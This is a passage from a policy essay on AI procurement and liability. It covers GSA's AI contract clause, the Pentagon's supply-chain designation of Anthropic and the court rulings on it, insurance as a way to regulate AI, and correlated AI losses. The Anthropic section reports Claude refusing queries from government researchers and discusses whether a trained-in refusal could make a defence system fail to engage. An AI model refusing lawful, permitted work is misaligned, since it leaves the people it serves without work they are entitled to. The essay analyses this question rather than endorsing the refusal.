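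The exit terms also do little to secure a fallback. When a developer retires a model, the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the successor, but an agency that wants to keep the old version in reserve has to negotiate for that separately.

### What the clause does not reach

The clause would not have covered Horizon, Robodebt or the Dutch risk model, because none of them used a language model. Many systems that score payments for fraud or flag benefit claims don't use one either. A supplier whose programmers used an LLM to write a benefits system's code would probably be exempt too, because this is back-office use, even though an error in that code could stop payments to thousands of families. These limits are easy to defend as part of a rule to protect government data. They are poorly suited to controlling systems that people depend on, because those families need the system to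 work however the supplier built it.

The clause also covers only purchases under GSA's contracts, so it doesn't apply to a private bank's fraud model. It could extend to purchases by state and local governments, which can buy Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT through GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add the clause to that catalogue in a revision scheduled for 6 November 2026. But a state that buys directly from a consulting firm, as Michigan does for Bridges, has to write its own terms.

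**Suppliers who do not control the model.** The company that signs the contract has often built its product around someone else's model. It is responsible to the government for meeting the clause, even though it cannot inspect the model or prevent an update. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raised this objection on behalf of companies that sell to the government. If the developer replaces a model with two weeks' warning, the supplier cannot give the agency 30 days' notice. The separate rule for retired models is more realistic, but the agency's warning then depends on how much the developer gives, and the supplier can take up to a week to pass it on.

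GSA's new rule makes suppliers pass the relevant duties down to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys or operates the AI and handles government data. Nvidia had argued for this during the consultation, saying that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The June draft had tied duties to four defined roles, including developer. The new rule is easier on a developer that publishes a model and never sees the government's files, and demanding incident reports from such a company would be pointless. But that developer's decisions may still determine whether the product works, and the rule may then give the agency no power over the developer. A developer that handles the data may also refuse the terms if the supplier is a small customer. The supplier must then find another model or give up the government's business, and an agency with few bidders may prefer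 to relax the terms.

Past audits give some reason to doubt that agencies will use their contractual rights well. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 21 cloud-computing contracts at five departments against ten recommended practices, including stating how the agency would get its data back and what penalties the supplier would face for poor service. Only seven contracts met all ten, and one met none. A standard clause should help, since contracting officers would no longer have to remember each term. However, the audit examined what the contracts contained, not whether agencies enforced them, and agencies may not impose the penalties their contracts allow.

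City governments may have even less control. For a 2025 paper, Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. They found that AI often arrives outside the usual competitive process, for example as a low-cost purchase or a new feature in software the city already has. Cities don't negotiate exit terms when a vendor simply adds a feature to existing software. Nineteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but it could plausibly happen in any office that already rents its software.

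GSA's clause is too new for anyone to have audited it. To enforce it, agencies will need people who can read a notice of a model change, rerun the agency's tests within 30 days and judge whether the results justify a suspension. The automated assessments could reduce that work if someone has designed them around the cases the agency handles. A general test of truthfulness would probably not reveal that a tool omits medical evidence from appeals. Suppliers also have lawyers to advise them on the terms. In April 2026 the law firm Bradley advised contractors to negotiate before accepting the March draft, which allowed the two sides to revise some of its terms on data and intellectual property.

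Buyers under pressure have the least bargaining power. A state that distributes $2 billion a year in food assistance could lose $300 million annually in federal penalties for errors. An official who delayed buying an error-detection tool for six months to secure a tested fallback and a right to export data would have to justify the delay in light of that possible loss, even though the tool might not reduce errors at all. The Post Office had even less room to bargain when it extended Fujitsu's work on Horizon. A standard clause gives such buyers some protection without negotiation, but only if it was already in the contract when the pressure began.

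## What happens when a government and a supplier disagree about a system's limits?

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, has far more bargaining power than a state benefits agency. In 2026 it used that power against Anthropic, which wanted to keep two limits on its AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024.

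Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department accepted these limits at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

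### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. His objection to surveillance was partly that the law was not written with AI in mind. An agency may lawfully hold records on millions of people but lack the analysts to read them all, whereas a model could.

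On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

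On 27 February President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, his statement would bar a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban on commercial activity.

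Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

| Measure | What it prohibited | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive, 27 February | Any federal agency's use of Anthropic's products | Injunction bars agencies from enforcing it |
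| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Same injunction |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic's supply of products for national security systems | California court set it aside |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Use of Anthropic's products by the department, or by contractors in their work for it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

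### Two statutes, two results

Both laws let the government exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Congress passed what became § 3252 in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through a globalised technology industry. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Challenges under FASCSA go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

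In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The government justified its measures with a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after the public announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and cannot see what the department asks the model. The government offered nothing to contradict this and stopped defending Michael's claim. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

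The only remaining reason was distrust, which the memo tied to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving the company no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them beforehand. Hegseth had declared, as the statute requires him to, that no less intrusive measure would work, but Lin noted in her order that the record contains no discussion of such measures.

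The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. Dependence on Claude did not count against removing it here, because the main user wanted it removed.

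On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas had no reason to doubt that the company acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The majority held only that FASCSA does not require a bad motive, and did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 does.

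Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA also requires malicious intent and that Congress meant it for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

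Her reading fits the list better, since a general phrase that follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" would normally mean something similar. The majority's reading also has some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary". But every software company arranges and controls how its product works, so the majority's definition excludes almost nobody. The limits on the power then have to come from the Secretary's other findings, such as that removal is necessary, and the court reviews those only for reasonableness.

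The judges in Washington also disagreed with Lin about process and speech. Mondaq reports that they considered the department's failure to give advance notice a harmless error, and Anthropic's petition quotes them as saying that notice would not have changed the Secretary's decision. They may be right, since the department seems to have kept the exclusion after reconsidering it in about June. But by then Hegseth had already announced that "this decision is final". On speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. That finding is easier to accept for the narrow FASCSA designation than for the sweeping public directives that Lin was also judging. But Michael's memo lists statements to the press among the things that raised the risk.

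### Training as the source of the risk

After the government gave up the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude once it was deployed, the majority placed the risk earlier, in training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic could and would use training to enforce the limits in its contracts, so the department had grounds to fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude would "fail to engage". Since Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, he considered manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk.

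The majority relied on two incidents. In one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

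The other incident concerned an overseas military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The majority saw evidence that Anthropic had said the operation would break its terms. On the same record, Lin saw only that an unnamed executive had "questioned" Claude's use in a conversation with a software vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

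So neither incident shows the military's own version refusing an order. The worry about training is still serious, because a model trained to avoid autonomous killing might also refuse a lawful air-defence task that its makers never considered. The department lowers this risk by testing each new model and deciding whether to install it, but no test can cover every situation in a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

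But other suppliers' models are unpredictable too, and developers commonly train them to refuse some requests. The majority distinguished Anthropic by its willingness to enforce its terms. That inference is partly reasonable, because a company that has agreed to a use has less reason to train its model against it. However, the government's position in California undermines it. The department said there that it feared secret changes to the model "regardless of" its contractual rights, and Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by signing. If she was right, the refusal to sign is unlikely to fully explain the exclusion.

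### Who should set the limits?

The government argues first that voters can replace a president and a Congress but have no say over who runs a software company. If every supplier attached its own conditions to lawful operations, commanders would have to check their plans against many private policies, and might not learn what one of them meant until the middle of a fight. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A military would understandably reject that arrangement. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a product that missions depend on.

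These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, as Lin agreed it could, but weaker reasons to punish a company that has offered to leave. Anthropic knows from its own testing where Claude fails, and a manufacturer may ordinarily decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. If a supplier can be excluded for publicly calling a use unsafe, others will be less candid about their own products' weaknesses. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI warned of this effect on professional debate.

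However, the safety argument doesn't cover everything Anthropic wanted. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance would largely stand even if Claude did the work perfectly, so it was partly a judgement about policy. A company has no special authority on policy, but it doesn't need any to turn down a sale.

The best argument for going further than a refusal to buy is that a contractor could build Claude into a weapons system without the department having chosen it. Lin answered that Michael never raised this concern in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. The department could probably also use its own contracts to forbid particular components, which would protect its systems without calling the supplier a security risk.

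### Exclusion as a form of procurement

Exclusion is a government's strongest procurement tool because it can cost a supplier much more than the contract in dispute. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's value. Anthropic had a strong incentive to estimate high, but more than a hundred business customers did contact it about the designation. Many smaller suppliers under the same pressure would have accepted the government's terms.

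A government can use this power to remove limits as easily as to impose them. GSA's standard clause from September requires suppliers to support human oversight, while Hegseth's January order requires them to give up restrictions on use. He told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. One supplier's limit therefore does little to protect the public if its competitors are willing to sell without it. A law against the same use would bind the government whichever model it bought. The majority's reasoning also gives developers a reason not to publish the values they train into a model, since the government may be able to use them as evidence of "manipulation".

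Removing Claude has been slow, even for a government that called the matter urgent. The department gave itself 180 days to do it. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, health department officials told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so they evidently had no ready list of what relied on Claude. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members would have to re-engineer products and had no clear guidance on work that already contained Claude's output. A company can find its live connections to Claude fairly easily, but it may have no record of which parts of last year's code Claude wrote.

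The FASCSA ban is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Mondaq explains that contractors may keep using Claude for unrelated work, and have to remove it from a defence contract only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing. They must also make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether their subcontractors use it. The department's deadline to stop using Anthropic's products was 30 September, but Steptoe noted on 19 October that the department had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. In October, GSA also expanded the deal through which other agencies buy Claude. A contractor may therefore have to remove Claude from a product for one department while selling the same product with Claude to another.

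Contractors also do not know how long the ban will last. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided two days later. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but a contractor that pays to replace Claude now may learn within months that it did not have to.

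## When does insurance make the insured more careful?

The Department of War could put pressure on Anthropic because it was a valuable customer. An insurer has a different kind of influence over a company. It must pay if the company causes harm that the policy covers, so it has its own reason to ask how the company tests its system and what happens when the system fails. But because the insurer covers the loss, the company has less reason to be careful. Insured companies may end up safer or more dangerous than uninsured ones, depending on which effect is stronger.

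Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort insurers' methods into seven groups, ranging from pricing by risk to working with public regulators. For example, an insurer asked to provide liability cover for a vendor of ambulance-dispatch software can charge less if the vendor tests each update on real addresses. As a condition of cover, it can require the vendor to have a way to restore the previous version, and it can send an engineer to check that this works. By pooling claims from many vendors, it may spot a pattern that no single vendor could see. It can also refuse to insure the vendor, which matters most if hospitals won't buy from an uninsured supplier.

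Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that insurers could regulate risk better than governments in some fields. A condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, explains that agencies often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate and earn nothing extra for getting it right, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. An insurer can also offer a discount for a precaution and let each customer compare it with the cost, instead of deciding whether the precaution is worthwhile for everyone. Car insurers often take 20% off for owners who fit LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it protects other cars on the street too. An insurer that covers many of those cars gains from this wider protection, unlike the owner who paid for the transmitter.

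### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Suppose a careful operator has expected losses of $1 million a year and a careless one $3 million. Taking care costs $0.5 million a year, and half the operators are careless. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $2 million to break even, ignoring its own expenses. The careful operator then spends $2.5 million a year on premiums and care, while the careless one spends $2 million.

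The operator now gains nothing from taking care, so it may stop. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Or the careful operator may cancel its policy because it decides that $2 million is too much to pay for cover against $1 million of expected losses. This is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers buy the most cover because the insurer cannot tell risks apart. Either way, the insurer is left with only operators whose expected losses are $3 million, and has to raise the premium to match.

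An inspection can prevent this. If it costs $0.2 million and reliably proves that an operator is careful, that operator pays $1.7 million in total for its premium, its care and the inspection, while the careless operator pays $3 million.

| Situation | Careful operator's yearly cost | Careless operator's yearly cost | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, operator pays for all its harm | $1.5m | $3.0m | $1.5m |
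| Insurer cannot tell operators apart | $2.5m | $2.0m | −$0.5m |
| Insurer inspects | $1.7m | $3.0m | $1.3m |
| No insurance, operator can pay for only a fifth of its harm | $0.7m | $0.6m | −$0.1m |

The inspection has to cost less than the operator saves by taking care. For an operator a tenth of the size, care would cost $50,000 and cut expected losses from $300,000 to $100,000. If the inspection still cost $200,000, the careful operator's total expected cost would be $350,000, compared with $300,000 for a careless one. Insurers therefore tend to send engineers to large customers and questionnaires to small ones.

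A cheaper method is to leave the operator with part of each loss. If the operator bears 30% of each loss, taking care saves it $0.6 million a year and costs it $0.5 million, so care is worthwhile even without an inspection. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that this is simply less insurance.

### Regulation or damage control?

In their 2022 critique of "regulation by insurance", Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance itself creates. In the table, for example, an operator that pays for all the harm it causes gains $1.5 million from being careful. Insurance without inspection removes that incentive, and inspection restores $1.3 million of it, so the insured operator has slightly less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. The LoJack discount may work partly by restoring an incentive to prevent theft that car insurance had weakened.

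They also doubt that competing insurers will do much more than this. If an insurer spends money to make a customer safer, a rival can win that customer with a lower premium and benefit from the reduced risk. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) goes further and warns that insurers may want to keep long-term risks high, because people don't buy insurance against dangers that no longer exist. This is possible in principle, but American car insurers worked to reduce risk when they paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

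Abraham and Schwarcz's argument is weaker where firms were already careless before they bought insurance. The operator in the last row of the table is judgment-proof, and care would save it only $0.4 million, which is less than care costs. If the law made it insure its full liability, with an inspection, it would gain $1.3 million from care. The insurance has to be compulsory because the operator would not choose to pay $1.7 million to avoid expected losses of $0.6 million.

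Liability insurance covers only what the law makes a firm pay. If fraud software wrongly freezes an account and the customer has no claim for the missed rent, the bank's insurer has nothing to pay and so no reason to examine the software. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a Californian policy report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), says that insurance probably will not work without liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the frontier AI law California passed later in 2025 requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, but does not focus on making them liable for harm.

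### Boilers, fuel tanks and oil wells

Steam boilers are the classic case of insurance making the insured more careful. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The following year businessmen and engineers in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold insurance and regular inspections together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion and faulty valves and told owners what to repair, and the company could withdraw cover from owners who refused. For much of its history it reportedly spent more on inspections than on claims.

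Boilers suited this approach. An explosion wrecked the owner's own factory, so owner and insurer both had reason to prevent one, and a trained person could see most of the warning signs. A boiler also changes little between inspections. Explosions became much rarer, but nobody ran a controlled comparison. Owners who bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Better steel and the engineering codes of the early twentieth century also made all boilers safer.

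Later studies have better designs. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) followed leaks from underground fuel tanks for 14 years, during which one state abolished its public clean-up fund and left owners to buy private insurance priced by risk. Leaks fell by more than 20%. This is good evidence that insurance priced by risk prevents leaks better than a public fund that ignores risk. It does not show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured owners would have been, so Abraham and Schwarcz could accept the finding without giving up their argument.

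Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers used the state's staged introduction of an insurance requirement to compare producers already under the rule with those not yet under it. About 6% of producers left the business immediately. Most were small, and they were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Pollution outcomes improved sharply. Some of the improvement probably came from driving out bad operators rather than from making anyone more careful. That is a good result in oil production, but it would be a problem if the operator that left were a city's only dispatch provider.

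There is evidence from car insurance that being insured can make drivers more careful, and evidence that it can make them less careful. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored. He also cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers took out insurance.

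### Cyber insurance and the missing reports

Insurance against hacking resembles AI insurance more closely, because the technology changes quickly and the damage often comes through software that the customer did not write. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least four million American firms had cyber insurance by 2020, twice as many as in 2016. Yet the research it reviews found that this insurance had done little to improve prevention. For years, insurers judged applicants largely by long annual questionnaires that the applicants filled in themselves.

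Insurers also learned too little from past attacks. A policyholder that discovers a breach usually calls a hotline that a law firm runs for the insurer. A lawyer often then hires the technical investigators on the policyholder's behalf. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents, and a report that the policyholder had ignored a known weakness would be very damaging. Legal privilege can protect such a report if the investigators were helping a lawyer give legal advice. Showing the report to outsiders may forfeit that protection, so lawyers often refuse to give written findings even to the insurer.

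Woods and colleagues interviewed 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people working in insurance and 5 others. They also mapped which investigators 24 insurers recommended to their customers, and tested their conclusions about insurers in an open online workshop. The lawyers would not have joined a workshop, so the researchers sent them a written summary for comment. Most participants said lawyers discourage formal reports or written advice on what to fix. Insurers mostly rely on word of mouth for the findings.

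*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) finds that lawyers increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. The two studies share three authors and appear to draw on many of the same interviews, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Interviews also cannot show how many later attacks better records would have prevented.

Insurers helped to create this arrangement. A lawyer who keeps a report out of court can save the insurer money on the current claim. Losing the report's lessons makes future claims more expensive, but those claims are spread across the market, so each insurer bears only a small part of the cost. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, and in return requiring firms to disclose specified technical facts about each breach. A similar rule could help with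 AI, because a vendor whose update sent ambulances to the wrong streets would have the same reason to let its lawyers control the investigation.

Cyber insurers have improved, however. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on questionnaires. It adds that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers price the total risk fairly well. But an insurer can profit from a steady level of hacking without reducing it. Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) treats the history of cyber insurance as a warning against relying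 on insurers to make AI developers safer.

### When to expect a net gain

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout accepts part of the sceptics' case, arguing that insurance can reduce harm overall only if firms were already too careless because of something such as competition, overconfidence, or having too few assets to pay for a disaster. He expects the most room for improvement in rare accidents that cost more than about $100 million and hurt people who are not the firm's customers. A patient waiting for an ambulance, for example, did not choose the dispatch software, so they can't respond to an unsafe product by taking their business elsewhere, as a customer could.

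Insurers do more to make the insured careful when they cover a few large firms, since each inspection then protects a lot of money. A high policy limit also helps, because waiting to learn about risks from claims would be too expensive. Strict liability works better than negligence because it leaves less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness. It also helps if harm appears soon after the conduct that caused it. Asbestos claims arrived decades after workers breathed the dust, too late for higher premiums to prevent the exposure.

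Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones, and Trout especially favours mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. A mutual has no outside shareholders to satisfy, and members have reason to watch one another. He also prefers one dominant insurer to many, because rivals then cannot benefit from its safety work.

Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot to make frontier AI developers safer, but probably won't without a new law. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research that one of them pays for also benefits its competitors. Without such a law, insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. Trout would require the few developers at the frontier to have at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would not let captives provide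 it. Developers could set up a mutual insurer, and if they didn't, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly. He expects little from a broader requirement with limits of around $100 million, because insurers would spread their attention over many customers and wait for claims.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would benefit if more people believed that insurance can govern AI, though he says the company did not fund the research. His proposal for a mutual insurer owned by developers looks less self-serving because it would not obviously bring AIUC business. His best precedent is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which he says was roughly right, while a government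 report expected one about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

But reactors stay much the same for decades, while AI developers release new models every few months. Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to set premiums that reflect a particular AI company's precautions. They could still base premiums on the company's size and the sectors it serves, which he argues would at least discourage excessive deployment. But a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size in the same sectors, as in the second row of the table. Making coverage conditional on specific safeguards would help, provided that the insurer knows which safeguards work.

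The conditions are less favourable for many operators of coordination infrastructure. A public benefits agency may pay its own claims instead of buying insurance. Its mistakes tend to be small and numerous, and each affects a family that may never sue. Insurance is more likely to make a dispatch vendor with a large policy careful, because the vendor's failures can injure people and an insurer can test its software.

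### How insurers test an AI system

Several companies already test AI models as part of insuring them. According to Newsmax, the specialist AI insurer Armilla looks for vulnerabilities in a model before agreeing to cover it and checks whether the customer's risk management follows international standards. It declines to cover applications focused on mental health or anything related to medical diagnosis. Refusals like these may keep some products off the market, but a vendor can still sell its product without insurance.

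Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers of other insurers, covers companies that design AI models and companies that use them. Since 2018 it has backed performance guarantees, in which a developer promises customers that a model will reach a certain accuracy and Munich Re pays if it falls short. This requires an estimate of how often the model fails, based on data not used to train it. Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance, told Newsmax that no technical method can fully prevent errors, which is true and also gives companies a reason to buy the insurance.

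AIUC's own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. To earn a certificate, a company must pass an audit of its controls and tests in which people try to make its agent misbehave. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, two of AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, and Trout, who was then consulting for the company, argue that insurance can reward safer AI as fire insurance once rewarded safer buildings. A company that both writes the test and sells the policy has a reason to pass its customers. The prospect of paying claims should keep it strict, but start-ups in this market often sell policies backed by larger insurers, which then bear most of the loss.

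Even an honestly run test can't rule out rare errors. Suppose an insurer runs 3,000 emergency calls through the dispatch software and it gets every address right. The insurer can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one mistake. If the software handles 2 million calls a year, an error rate just below 0.1% could still send almost 2,000 ambulances to the wrong place. The estimate also assumes that real calls resemble the test calls. If the test included few streets with similar names, the software could confuse such streets much more often than the result suggests.

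The estimate also applies only to the version the insurer tested. After an update, the vendor may have a certificate for software it no longer runs. A policy could require the vendor to report every material change and undergo a new test before cover continues, but the developer of the underlying model may alter it without telling the vendor. AIUC's standard partly addresses this by requiring some outside tests to be repeated at least every three months, but a faulty update could still run for most of that time.

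An insurer can retest software more cheaply than it can retest a boiler. Trout points out that trying to break a live AI system costs far less than testing a nuclear plant to its limits. With access to the dispatch system, the insurer could rerun its 3,000 calls every night and find most sudden failures by morning. It would have to keep changing some of the calls, or the vendor could tune the software to pass them.

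Tests can show how often a system makes a mistake, but insurers also need claims data to learn what a mistake costs. Trout wrote in January 2026 that AI losses were already mounting on insurers' balance sheets, although a month earlier he had found almost no loss data for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. These findings are compatible because insurers can learn little about a disaster from ordinary lawsuits over copyright or bad advice. Some AI losses are probably hidden among claims on general policies that don't mention AI. Cyber insurers have begun to pool some of their loss data through two consortia, more than twenty years after the first cyber policies. AI insurers could start sooner, but Trout notes that insurers sometimes underprice a new kind of cover to collect data that their rivals lack.

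## Who bears a loss that strikes many users at once?

An insurer that knows the average cost of an AI mistake can still go bankrupt if most of its customers file claims in the same year. Losses are correlated when they share a cause, such as one widely used model, and so affect many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the failures are independent, a typical year's claims differ from that average by about $31 million (the standard deviation, $10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)). With $190 million, the insurer could pay every claim in 99.5% of years, the standard EU law sets for insurers.

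Now suppose all the firms use one model, which fails for everyone or for no one. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It needs $10 billion to meet the same standard. Premiums supply a little of that, and the rest comes from investors, who are assumed in the table to want 8% a year for putting their money at risk.

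| How the 1,000 firms fail | Funds needed | Investors' capital | Yearly cost of capital | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $190m | $90m | $7m | $107,000 |
| In four equal groups, each with its own model | $2.5bn | $2.4bn | $192m | $292,000 |
| All together | $10bn | $9.9bn | $792m | $892,000 |

Few firms would pay $892,000 to insure against an expected loss of $100,000. The example is extreme, since some users of a faulty model would catch its errors or still be running an older version. But insurers can't easily tell how much less extreme a real case would be.

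Insurers usually share disaster losses with reinsurers, which can offset a bad hurricane season in Florida against a quiet year in Japan, but an AI model used in both places can fail in both on the same day. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that a hurricane has an outside cause and a measurable strength, whereas a model can fail its users because of a bad update, a security flaw or a regulator's order to withdraw it. It is therefore hard to define which events a reinsurer covers.

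### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured recent case of such a loss involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

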